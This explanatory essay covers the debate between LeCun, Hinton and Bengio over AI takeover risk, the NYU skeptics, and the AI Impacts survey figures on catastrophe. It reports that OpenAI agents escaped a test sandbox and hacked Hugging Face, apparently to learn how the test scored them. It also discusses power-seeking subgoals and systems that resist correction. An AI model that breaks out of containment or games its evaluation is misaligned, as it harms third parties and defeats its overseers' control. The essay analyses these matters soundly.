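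People make predictions by ignoring most of the detail. An engineer can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature without knowing where any single molecule is. LeCun wants AI to learn simplified descriptions of this kind and use them to make predictions. The result would be a world model, which predicts the state that would follow from the present state and a possible action. A machine with a good world model could use it to test plans before acting on them. LeCun told Manyika that a pure language model cannot do this, and that newer systems, which generate many answers and pick the best, do only a "very primitive" kind of search.

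He has repeated this all year. In January he warned in a New York Times interview that the industry was heading for a "dead end", according to NYU (2026). At the VivaTech fair in Paris in June, he called people who expect larger language models to lead to superintelligence "LLM pilled", as French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported. On October 12 he told an audience in Seoul that language models could not reliably predict the consequences of actions, according to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026).

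LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics. In a United Nations speech transcribed in Belshaw's (2026) *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he said that language models could invent new things in both fields because computers can automatically check whether a program or proof is correct. This concession matters because AI research consists largely of coding and mathematics, so a system good at nothing else could still help invent the methods LeCun says are missing. Even if his first step is true of language models, it may be little help in estimating how long people have to prepare.

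LeCun is skeptical only about what today's methods can do, and has never argued that human-level AI is impossible. He told Manyika there was "no question in my mind" that machines would eventually match people in every domain. He told the UN that this would take much longer than two or three years.

### Intelligence without ambition

LeCun also claims that an intelligent machine would not want to rule. In his 2023 interview with TIME, he argued that the desire to dominate evolved in social species with hierarchies, including ours. Orangutans are clever but live mostly alone, and according to LeCun they have no wish to dominate anyone. He added that the most intelligent humans are usually not the ones who want to lead.

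This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence automatically brings ambition, but it doesn't address Hinton's scenario, in which a machine gets rid of people because they are in the way of some other goal. Such a machine would not need a desire to dominate people, just as construction workers don't need a desire to dominate the ants under a building site.

LeCun's best reply is that engineers choose the goals and can also choose the limits. He told TIME that designers could "hard-wire" objectives into a system so that it could not produce an output that broke them. This fits naturally with a world model. The system would predict where each possible plan leads and then solve a problem like this one:

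find the plan with the lowest task cost, such that every predicted state satisfies every guardrail

For example, a household robot asked to fetch coffee quickly would discard any plan in which it predicted knocking someone over, however fast the plan was. It would reject dangerous subgoals in the same way. This is stronger protection than training a chatbot to refuse bad requests, because the system rules out the harmful plan before it acts.

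But the check applies only to what the robot predicts. If its world model is wrong, it may knock someone over without having foreseen it. The designers also have to define harm in a way that a very capable planner cannot evade on a technicality. LeCun thought this was easier than people supposed, since it was "somewhat similar to designing laws for people". The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because people find loopholes in laws all the time, and laws still work partly because no lawbreaker is much more powerful than everyone else put together.

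LeCun's safety plan also does not fit today's agents, which run on language models, because its hard-wired guardrails belong to a kind of AI that he is still developing. In Seoul he said that developers could fine-tune language models, meaning train them further, so that they did not give dangerous answers. But he had told Manyika that fine-tuning can never cover every question, and that beyond the training examples "you get nonsense". If so, fine-tuning presumably cannot cover every dangerous question either.

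### Jets and second chances

LeCun thinks fears of a takeover are misplaced, and he likes to compare AI with jet aircraft. He told TIME that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people in it without testing it. He argues that engineers made jets safe over decades and will do the same with AI. In Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that with proper safety standards AI would be safer to develop than a jet, according to 박's Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). He expects progress to be too gradual for a machine with superhuman powers to appear suddenly.

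TIME's editors noted in the interview that thousands of passengers died while engineers were making aviation safe. Hinton's objection goes further, since he told the Guardian that humanity will not get a second chance if AI takes over. What investigators learn from an air crash makes other aircraft safer, but nobody would be left to investigate a successful AI takeover.

Much of the dispute about control depends on whether engineers can learn enough from AI's early failures. LeCun expects that they can, which is plausible if AI improves slowly and those failures are small. But engineers may learn too little if a system can seem safe until it is strong enough to resist correction. Engineers have learned to control many dangerous technologies, which supports LeCun's view, though Hinton can answer that none of those technologies was smarter than the engineers.

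### What the agents did in July

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hinton told the Guardian that a few years earlier people would have treated the episode, with AI systems escaping control and learning to communicate with each other, as pure fantasy. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the hack or the year's other incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents.

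LeCun has a point about the sandboxes, because better ones would probably have prevented this attack. His other remark fits the facts less well. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the test calculated their scores. Nobody had asked them to break into another company's computers for that purpose. They came up with this harmful method while pursuing the task they had been given, which is very close to what Hinton means by a subgoal, although the damage was nothing like a takeover.

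Both accounts can be true. Someone might agree with LeCun that bad engineering was to blame and still worry that engineers at a leading company made such elementary mistakes. LeCun told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He meant this as a criticism of the laboratories, but it also weakens his assurance that competent engineering will keep AI safe.

### Who should control AI?

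LeCun has a serious fear of his own, that a few American and Chinese companies will own all the AI assistants. He told the UN that these assistants will soon supply most of what people read and hear, and that every one of them is biased in some way. He thinks such concentrated ownership would be "very dangerous" for culture, democracy and human rights. He proposes open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and he helped start Project Tapestry, in which countries and institutions train a shared model. Each participant keeps its own data and passes on only parameters, the numbers that store what the model has learned.

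LeCun therefore regards restrictions on access as a danger, not a safety measure. Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, reported that LeCun attacked the US government at VivaTech for blocking foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models, and compared this to banning the printing press. In a post on X in late November, LeCun accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of exaggerating the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal". Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, noted that Anthropic denies ever seeking a ban.

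In 2023, Amodei made the main argument against open models to the US Congress. Once a company has published a model, it can neither monitor how people use it nor take it back. A government can later lift a restriction on a model that turns out to be harmless, but nobody can recall a harmful model after its release. LeCun could respond that companies which come to control everyone's information may not give up that control, even if the danger turns out to be small.

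Hinton distrusts concentrated power too. He told the Guardian that Elon Musk and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel saw themselves as supermen who ought to run society. But he looks to governments for the solution, and in his BBC interview he called for stronger global regulation. He predicted that countries would cooperate to stop AI from replacing people, since they all want humanity to survive, but he was less sure that they would do so in time.

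The three laureates disagree most about whether to slow AI development. On September 12, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Hinton called this sensible and said it would be foolish to build systems smarter than people before anyone knows how to control them. A month later in Seoul, LeCun opposed a slowdown, although he accepted the need for safety standards.

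The table compares their positions on each question.

| Question | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will machines match human intelligence? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How soon? | Perhaps within a decade | Sooner than LeCun expects | Not in the next two or three years, and probably much later |
| By which method? | Language models are already a large step toward it | Current methods could lead there, and agents are the most dangerous kind | World models, after more breakthroughs |
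| Could a machine turn against people? | Yes, as a subgoal | Yes, and the possibility justifies caution | Not if engineers give it the right objectives |
| Can people keep control? | Nobody knows yet | Doubts that industry can be relied on | Yes, with guardrails and careful engineering |
| Who should control AI? | Governments acting together, not a few billionaires | The public, through policy, not commercial interests | As many countries and groups as possible, through open models |
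| What should governments do? | Support a slowdown and regulate globally | Apply the precautionary principle | Set safety standards and leave access open |

### Is the divide overplayed?

While LeCun was still at Meta, Bengio told Owen that he and LeCun disagreed about when the danger from AI would come and whether industry could contain it, but agreed that the danger was possible. Bengio thought this agreement should be enough to settle what governments ought to do.

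Some of what LeCun has said since then supports Bengio. LeCun expects machines to equal people in every domain, and he has spent years thinking about guardrails, which would be pointless if AI were safe without them. In 2023 he described AI safety, as Hinton could have, as a complicated engineering problem "that we haven't even begun to solve".

LeCun's latest statements are harder to reconcile with Bengio's view. He told Forlini in October that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. According to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, he had called talk of extinction "extremely destructive" in May, partly because it was making some high school students depressed. He also told Manyika that even when AI systems do better research than people, "we will still be their boss", which Hinton and Bengio think nobody can promise.

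Bengio is therefore right about the premises but wrong about the conclusion. LeCun agrees that a badly designed superintelligence could be dangerous, but only in the sense that a badly designed jet could be. He concludes that engineers should design it well, while Bengio wants governments to step in before they try. They can agree that a disaster is possible and still want opposite policies because LeCun thinks it is about as likely as an asteroid strike, whereas Bengio would not be surprised to see it within ten years.

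### What "worried" and "not worried" leave out

A reader who knows only that LeCun is "not worried" will probably not realize that he thinks some proposed safety measures threaten democracy. That reader may also assume LeCun thinks AI will never be very capable, when he expects it to equal people at everything. Calling Hinton and Bengio "worried" leaves out less, but it is still unclear whether the two men fear today's chatbots or some later system, and whether they want a ban, a pause or more research.

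Many combinations of views fit neither label. Someone might agree with LeCun that language models are a dead end and with Hinton that nobody could control a true superintelligence. This person would see no urgent need to stop current work but might want decades of safety research before anyone finished a working world model. Another person might expect superintelligence within five years and trust the guardrails to control it.

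Evidence could help resolve parts of the dispute, but the labels also make it look like a difference of temperament. If agents built on language models learn to plan reliably in the physical world, the first step in LeCun's argument will be in doubt. Hinton and Bengio will have less reason for alarm if guardrails hold when much more capable systems try hard to get around them.

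## Who were the New York University skeptics, and whom did they speak for?

In 2023, reporters could find several skeptics of AI extinction risk at New York University. Besides LeCun, they included Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, and three computer scientists, Kyunghyun Cho, Julian Togelius and Ernest Davis. The skeptics agreed less than the coverage suggested. Marcus could imagine AI leading to a nuclear war, Cho would not say how dangerous he thought AI was, and Davis had once written that he had no objection to halting AI research far short of human intelligence. But at least eight other people at NYU signed the extinction statement.

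Stories about Marcus and Cho gave NYU as their main credential. For LeCun, most reporters named Meta as well or instead. TIME mentioned both his jobs, while ABC News, in the extract published by the AI Now Institute, named only Meta. Without a count, it is unclear how often reporters quoted skeptics from NYU, or whether they quoted skeptics from other universities more often.

### Gary Marcus, "at least for now"

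The news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) published an interview with Marcus about his doubts, Jammot's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023), on June 4, five days after the extinction statement. The Star (2023) carried it in Malaysia, Taipei Times (2023) in Taiwan and TRENDS in the Middle East. Jammot identified Marcus as a "New York University emeritus professor".

Marcus's remarks were milder than the headline. He was not "that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because nobody had described the scenarios concretely enough. Jammot's opening kept this limit to the present, reporting that the threats "may currently be" overblown. The Taipei Times dropped the limit by changing the phrase to "could be", though it kept Marcus's own words further down. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN used the headline *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*,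 although Marcus was talking about AI in general. The technology site OnMSFT retold the story under the headline *The purported risk of human extinction posed by AI has been exaggerated*, with no time limit or hedge. These small changes turned a remark about how vague the scenarios were in 2023 into a judgment about the risk itself.

Marcus went on to say that people were building AI systems they could not control very well, and that this created many risks, "maybe not literally existential". In his example, someone uses AI to manipulate financial markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the quarrel escalates until it "winds up in nuclear war or something like that". Marcus didn't know whether such a war would cause extinction, but it would certainly be a catastrophe. He therefore considered existential risk speculative and catastrophic risk worth worrying about now. The headline gave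 no indication of his concern about catastrophic risk.

They would probably have placed Marcus next to LeCun, who disagreed with him about dangers such as misinformation. Marcus had been writing urgently about language models and misinformation. LeCun told TIME that people had been able to download generative models for years without using them on a massive scale for disinformation, cyberattacks or designing pathogens, and he compared such fears to the plots of James Bond villains. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, a post for the Communications of the ACM blog, Marcus listed several disagreements with Hinton about how neural networks work and how soon human-level AI would arrive, and then wrote that both men were "really, deeply worried about AI".

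His choices about which statements to sign also don't place him clearly in either camp. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. He told a Senate hearing in May that he had taken the letter "spiritually not literally". CIO Dive reported that he doubted the pause was necessary but agreed with the letter's emphasis on safety. At the same hearing he argued for a new national or international body for AI. He did not sign the extinction statement two weeks later, and asked why people who really believed in existential risk were working on AI at all.

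CIO Dive, like AFP, introduced Marcus as an emeritus professor at NYU. The two stories ran within about a week of each other, and both were accurate, though he endorsed a call for caution in one and played down the risk of extinction in the other. He was still skeptical about extinction in 2026, when he criticized the coverage of the Anthropic warnings.

### Kyunghyun Cho and the "hero scientist"

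Cho was an associate professor at NYU when VentureBeat interviewed him in June 2023. His early work on machine translation had helped lead to the transformer. He knew all three laureates well and had worked under Bengio. He objected to how much weight everyone else gave Hinton and Bengio's alarming opinions, not to the two men holding them.

Cho told VentureBeat that machine learning had always been the work of thousands of people over decades, and that no scientist had ever built a human-level machine by working alone in a laboratory for 20 years. But the organizers of open letters listed Hinton and Bengio first, and the media gave them similar prominence. Cho called this a "hero scientist" narrative. He had once thought it was harmless, but he now believed it gave a few individuals' predictions unearned authority.

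He also gave a more technical reason. Anyone judging the risk from AI has to assign a probability to each possible future and decide how bad it would be. Neither step resembles a measurement in the hard sciences, so two equally competent researchers can reach very different answers. This is as much a reason to doubt LeCun's confidence as Hinton's fear, though either man could still be right.

When VentureBeat asked Cho what he believed about AI risk, he replied that he didn't usually tell people, because he was "just one individual" and his authority was "not well-calibrated". He also thought it would be ridiculous to sign a letter claiming that there was absolutely no way a rogue AI could turn everyone into paperclips. Earlier in the interview, he had listed "potential rogue AI" alongside nuclear weapons and climate change, and said that of course these things could be dangerous.

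Cho objected to the debate's priorities. He had read the whole transcript of the Senate hearing and found no proposal for dealing with the harm AI was already doing, or for spreading its benefits. Senators had raised its military use, for example, but Sam Altman of OpenAI had offered nothing specific on how to regulate that use. Cho thought talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". He would rather have shown the public a steady stream of small successes. He spent half his working time at the biotechnology company Genentech, using computers to design drugs and antibodies.

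Someone can hold all these views and still think the chance of extinction is 5 percent. But Techzine's *Prominent researcher downplays AI fears*, a short retelling of the interview, began with the claim that Cho "questions AI's potential to pose an existential threat". He had questioned the attention the threat was getting and had expressly declined to estimate the threat itself. The headline also relied on his prominence, even though he had asked people in the interview not to take prominent researchers' word for things.

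Cho agreed with another researcher that the people driving the debate about existential risk were loud but "still a fringe group" in machine learning. He was referring to effective altruism, a movement whose donors supplied most of the funding for the Center for AI Safety. That claim requires evidence, and Cho gave no figures. Nor did he give any for how many researchers share the movement's fears, which could be many even if few belong to it. Like LeCun's tweet about face-palming, Cho's claim was one man's impression of his colleagues.

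### Julian Togelius and Ernest Davis

Togelius was much less guarded. In an April 2023 blog post called *Is Elden Ring an existential risk to humanity?*, Togelius (2023) compared AI to a violent video game. Elden Ring takes up about 50 gigabytes, nobody fully understands its code, and it can write to a player's hard drive and communicate over the internet, yet nobody expects it to kill us. Togelius answered the objection that Elden Ring is not AI by saying that "AI" is only the name of a research field, which tells us nothing about what a program can do.

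Togelius thought the word "intelligence" caused similar confusion. People notice that a system has one ability, such as writing fluent text, and worry about a different one, such as taking over a government. Because they call both "intelligence", the first seems to lead to the second. He wanted anyone predicting doom to drop the word and explain which systems could improve themselves, by how much, and how they would overpower a whole society.

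That is a reasonable demand, and Marcus's remark about concrete scenarios supports it. But part of the comparison is now out of date. Togelius wrote that he knew of no AI system that had goals and could modify itself and spread over the internet, at least not in any sense that didn't also apply to the video game Elden Ring. Elden Ring has never done anything like the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and that attack gives the people he was criticizing a concrete case to start from.

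By November 2023 Togelius had concluded that there was "no credible existential threat from AI". His concern was regulation. Governments can control nuclear weapons because uranium is scarce and enriching it takes special equipment, whereas AI runs on mathematics that any computer can do. He argued that effective limits on AI would therefore require monitoring what people did on their own computers. The argument is weaker for the most powerful models, because companies train them in huge data centers that would be about as hard to hide as an enrichment plant. Togelius expected researchers to get around such limits by finding new methods, perhaps by spreading the work over many ordinary computers.

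BGR covered Togelius's Elden Ring post in *AI Researcher Says AI Threat To Humanity's Existence Is 'Ridiculous'*. The headline was blunt but fair, since Togelius had called the argument about the game ridiculous and asked why the one about AI was any better. His opinion fits the role of NYU skeptic better than Marcus's or Cho's, but BGR did not mention NYU and described him only as "one AI researcher".

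Davis set out his view long before ChatGPT, in a review of *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that did much to popularize the fear of a takeover. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, objected that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity that could grow almost without limit, and assumed that power would grow with it. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse, but does not rule over mice. Nor does making a machine ten times faster allow it to do anything new, according to Davis, because a slower machine could do the same things in ten times the time. (In a conflict, however, ten times the time might be too long.)

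Davis also thought that teaching a machine ethics was one of the easier problems in AI. He suggested choosing a group of admirable people, all dead so that the machine could not manipulate them, and forbidding it from doing anything most of them would have seriously disapproved of. A machine clever enough to manipulate people would already have to understand their morals. But it could understand them without wanting to follow them, and Davis spent little time on that possibility.

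The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis had exaggerated Bostrom's claims. It said, for example, that Bostrom had never called building an intelligent machine easy or written that intelligence could be infinite. MIRI introduced Davis as an "NYU computer scientist".

Davis was more cautious than readers of that reply might have guessed. He called general AI "potentially dangerous", wanted every such machine to contain an off switch it could not block, and was willing to accept restrictions that would stop research far short of human intelligence. The signatories of the extinction statement asked for less nine years later. But accepting restrictions was an easy concession at the time, since Davis did not expect them to affect anyone's research in the foreseeable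 future.

### Two kinds of skeptic

Two terms help distinguish these professors. A capability skeptic doubts that current AI methods will reach human-level intelligence, whatever they think of the dangers. A risk skeptic thinks existential risk from AI is negligible, or too speculative to set priorities by. LeCun is both. Marcus is firmly a capability skeptic, and in his spring 2023 post *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he agreed with LeCun that language models were an "off-ramp" from the road to human-level AI. In June he was a risk skeptic about extinction, but not about lesser disasters. He saw no contradiction, because a system can do harm by being unreliable. In Scientific American, he argued in one article that human-level AI is not imminent and in another called systems like ChatGPT "potentially dangerous". Togelius is almost the reverse of Marcus. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*,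 Togelius (2025) objected to the term AGI, or artificial general intelligence, because no definition of it holds up, but he also wrote that AI's abilities were "advancing rapidly" and that people should talk more about the consequences. Cho took no position on either question, except to say that the risk was getting too much attention. If a reporter calls all four "skeptics" without saying what they doubt, most readers will probably assume they think AI is safe.

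### Samuel Bowman's alignment group

While these professors were expressing doubts, their NYU colleague Samuel Bowman was recruiting people to work on the problem. Bowman, an associate professor of linguistics, data science and computer science, was advertising jobs in alignment research at NYU by May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, according to a list of Bowman's posts on an AI safety forum. This recruiting led to the NYU Alignment Research Group.

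Bowman explained alignment to a former adviser, the linguist Chris Potts, in Potts's *Podcast episode* (2023) that February. He said that building an AI system consists roughly of two jobs. Developers first teach a model how language and the world work, then communicate to it what they want it to do. Alignment is the second job. Potts objected that this sounded like ordinary software improvement. Bowman replied that the term was most useful for thinking about future systems, which might know how to do what people want and still not do it.

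Potts also asked whose wishes the machines would follow, those of the rich or the poor, or of people not yet born. Bowman answered that many researchers treat that as a separate governance question and first try to make systems steerable by anyone. He wasn't sure the two questions could be separated so neatly, and planned to hire people who knew more about ethics and policy than he did. He wanted the group to connect researchers who called their work alignment with mainstream language researchers, who often distrusted them.

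One problem he worked on was how people can supervise an AI system on subjects where it outperforms them. For example, someone who isn't a chemist may not notice when a model's answer to an advanced chemistry question is wrong or deceptive. In workshop slides titled *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) proposed debates between AI systems with a human moderator. One system argues for an answer and another argues against it, in the hope that an ordinary person can recognize a mistake once it has been pointed out. Researchers have to test the method because it will fail if the better debater wins regardless of the truth.

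Bowman also helped run the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest with $250,000 in prize money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. It began as a project with a few NYU collaborators, who had failed to find clear examples themselves. The organizers gave several third prizes but no first prize. Bowman told Potts that some entries were interesting, but that none revealed a weakness important enough to change how people think about making models bigger.

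The experience fits a warning Bowman had given other language researchers. He told Potts that they treated exaggerating a system's abilities as a serious offense but thought it acceptable or even admirable to understate them. He argued that if researchers convinced themselves that models were weaker than they were, they would find it harder to deal with the models' effects on society. He was criticizing a habit in his field, not Marcus or LeCun, but his warning is a good reason to be careful with skepticism about AI capabilities that relies on last year's failures.

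Bowman also criticized the worried side, writing on the forum that "clumsy, arrogant presentations" of the case for concern were increasingly putting academics off. Cho, who told VentureBeat that too many people in Silicon Valley had a "savior complex", might well have agreed. Bowman nevertheless signed the extinction statement and wrote up a survey, run largely from NYU, in which many language researchers considered an AI catastrophe plausible.

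Bowman's NYU title, like LeCun's, left out his work at an AI company. He went on leave in 2022 and, according to his university web page, was spending most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic, while still advising research at NYU. The signature list gave both employers. A story that quoted Bowman against LeCun and identified him only as "an NYU professor" would have made a disagreement that was partly between Anthropic and Meta researchers look like one between two academics.

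### Who at NYU signed the statement?

At least eight people from NYU, including Bowman, had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* by October 2024. The signatories listed as "AI Scientists" include three other NYU researchers, He He, Mengye Ren and Tim Rudner. Those listed under "Other Notable Figures" include the philosopher David Chalmers; Jeff Sebo, who works on ethics and the environment; and two other faculty members, Anat Lechner and Joshua Lewis. Some of them may have signed after May 2023, since the center kept accepting signatures.

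Where people worked was also a poor guide to whether they signed. Meta's leaders had not signed the statement, but the later list includes a research scientist at Meta AI.

Four AI researchers at NYU signed, but that does not show that most of their colleagues disagreed with LeCun, Cho, Togelius and Davis. Nobody chose either group to represent the faculty, and people who say nothing in public may well outnumber both. A missing signature does not show disagreement either, since Cho says he never signs petitions and Marcus shared some of the signatories' worries. But the list does show how much depended on whom a reporter called. The reporter who called Cho could have called Ren or He instead and written, just as accurately, that an NYU professor thought the world should take the risk of extinction seriously.

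The label is an even worse guide to opinion in the wider field. When researchers reach the same conclusion independently, each one adds some evidence about what researchers think, but the NYU skeptics had ties to one another. Marcus and Davis had written a book together, Davis thanked Marcus for comments on the review of Bostrom, and Cho had worked with LeCun. Their reasons differ too much for them to have been simply repeating each other, but a reader who met three of them in three different stories had still heard from only one small part of the profession.

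## What do AI researchers say when asked how likely catastrophe is?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked AI researchers this question in four rounds of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The newest results, from researchers surveyed in 2024, appear in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title describes the technology as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 round was larger, with 2,778 respondents, and led to many headlines about extinction. The median answer that year was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

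### Whom AI Impacts asked

In October 2023 Katja Grace, who leads the survey, and several colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published peer-reviewed AI research in the previous year. They chose five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal, JMLR, and invited every author whose contact details they could find. Machine learning researchers publish most of their work at conferences, so these venues cover much of the field's best-regarded research. A doctoral student with one accepted paper got the same invitation as a famous professor, and their answers counted equally.

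*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025. The survey it reports was the largest of AI researchers until University College London ran a bigger one, whose organizers came to very different conclusions about researchers' worries.

To keep the survey short, a computer assigned most questions to random subsets of the respondents, so nobody answered every question. Only about a quarter answered a particular question about extinction because the others received a different version, but some critics concluded that the others had skipped it. Because the versions were assigned at random, each subset should resemble the whole group, apart from small random differences.

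### Four questions about the worst outcome

All respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They then had to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

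Later, each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to existential risk as defined earlier and broader than extinction alone. One was about the chance that future AI advances would cause such an outcome. Another was about the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it. The third repeated the first with a time limit of 100 years.

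| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Number who answered | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

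These answers are not quite consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the median answer was 10 percent among respondents who read about loss of control and 5 percent among those who read the general question. Perhaps naming a specific cause made disaster easier to imagine. Respondents also seem to have favored round numbers, which would explain why the 100-year limit lowered the share answering 10 percent or more but left the median at exactly 5.

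The figures have changed little since 2016, when the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was also 5 percent. Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. ChatGPT came out in that period, Hinton left Google and hundreds of people signed the extinction statement, so a newspaper reader might have expected a rise. Grace and colleagues drew respondents from four more publication venues in 2023, but this probably doesn't explain the fall, since researchers who had published in the original two answered much like everyone else. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that nearly all the questions also stayed the same.

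### Why the mean is three times the median

The median answer to the general question about AI advances was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) also reports. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are listed from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people who answered.

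Suppose that only five researchers had replied, with these answers:

0%, 1%, 5%, 15%, 60%

The median is the middle answer, 5 percent. The mean is (0 + 1 + 5 + 15 + 60) ÷ 5 = 16.2 percent. Four of the five people gave an answer below the mean, and the one who answered 60 percent accounts for most of it. If that person changed their answer to 95 percent, the mean would rise to 23.2 percent and the median would stay at 5 percent.

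Researchers' actual answers followed the same pattern, with many low numbers and a smaller group of very high ones. Because no answer can be below zero, no single low answer can offset one of 80 or 90 percent in the average.

Which figure to report depends on what a reader wants to know. The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean has some appeal for a government that wants to combine everyone's judgment into a single estimate, because it reflects how high the worried minority's estimates are. Neither shows how divided researchers are. A median of 5 percent could come from a field in which everyone says 5 percent or from one in which half say zero and half say 10, since the median of an even number of answers is halfway between the middle two. The share of researchers whose answers are above some threshold is more useful for showing that division.

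Many headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. They presented one number from the middle of a very wide range as a shared conclusion, and shortened "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to extinction. The text of Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* was more accurate, reporting that a majority put the risk at 5 percent or higher. Grace told New Scientist that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was much more telling than the exact percentage.

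### Hope and fear in the same person

Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought the worst outcome was.

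One of the worried optimists would say yes if a reporter asked "Are you hopeful about AI?" and could also say yes if asked whether AI poses a risk of extinction. Differences in the questions may explain some apparent conflicts between surveys. In 2023 the Generation Lab, a polling company, asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end", and 72 percent were optimistic. That result is compatible with ESPAI's, although the two would lead to very different headlines.

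The respondents also worried about many harms other than extinction. Grace and colleagues described eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next 30 years. Eighty-six percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, 79 percent for the manipulation of public opinion, 73 percent for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 73 percent for authoritarian rulers using AI to control people. None of these scenarios requires an AI to have goals of its own. Respondents could rate every scenario as highly as they liked, so concern about these does not imply a lack of concern about existential risk.

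Respondents were less sure that AI would seek power, the mechanism that Hinton fears most. Of eleven traits that leading AI systems might have by 2043, taking actions to attain power was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not. But 54 percent saw a very important problem, or one of the most important in the field, in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an advanced AI might follow people's instructions literally and still not do what they meant. A majority also considered this problem harder than others in AI. Respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now, which is reasonable for someone who expects the dangerous systems to arrive decades later.

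Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 percent in 2016. Yet 55 percent of those who answered another question thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Bengio could cite the first result and LeCun the second. Many respondents may well have held both views, since a danger can be real even if most people who talk about it have misunderstood it.

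### Did the wording produce the numbers?

Scientific American reported objections from two researchers. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to how the questions framed the subject. The question about long-run outcomes is the most open to this objection, because respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. A capability skeptic who thinks it never will could answer only hypothetically. Such an answer supplies only the second of the two chances in the formula for p(doom) given earlier and leaves out how likely the machines are to arrive.

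But the other three questions did not include that assumption, and a larger share of respondents answered 10 percent or more on each of them. If the assumption had been inflating the estimates, removing it should have lowered them. The five-way division probably lowered the estimates, because respondents also had to spread their 100 percent over good and neutral outcomes. The mean for an extremely bad outcome on that question was only 9 percent.

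Mentioning extinction may also have prompted respondents to think of it. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that half of the respondents had considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. This answers the complaint that the survey dealt only with doom. Any effect of asking about extinction at all remains, but a survey can't measure opinion about extinction without mentioning it.

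Wording had a much larger effect on the dates that respondents gave for human-level AI. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. Grace and colleagues reported the gap of about 70 years but could not fully explain it, and they warned that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting.

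Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates who were not AI experts to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Some of them first read examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. ESPAI respondents who wrote "5 percent" might similarly have meant only that the risk was small.

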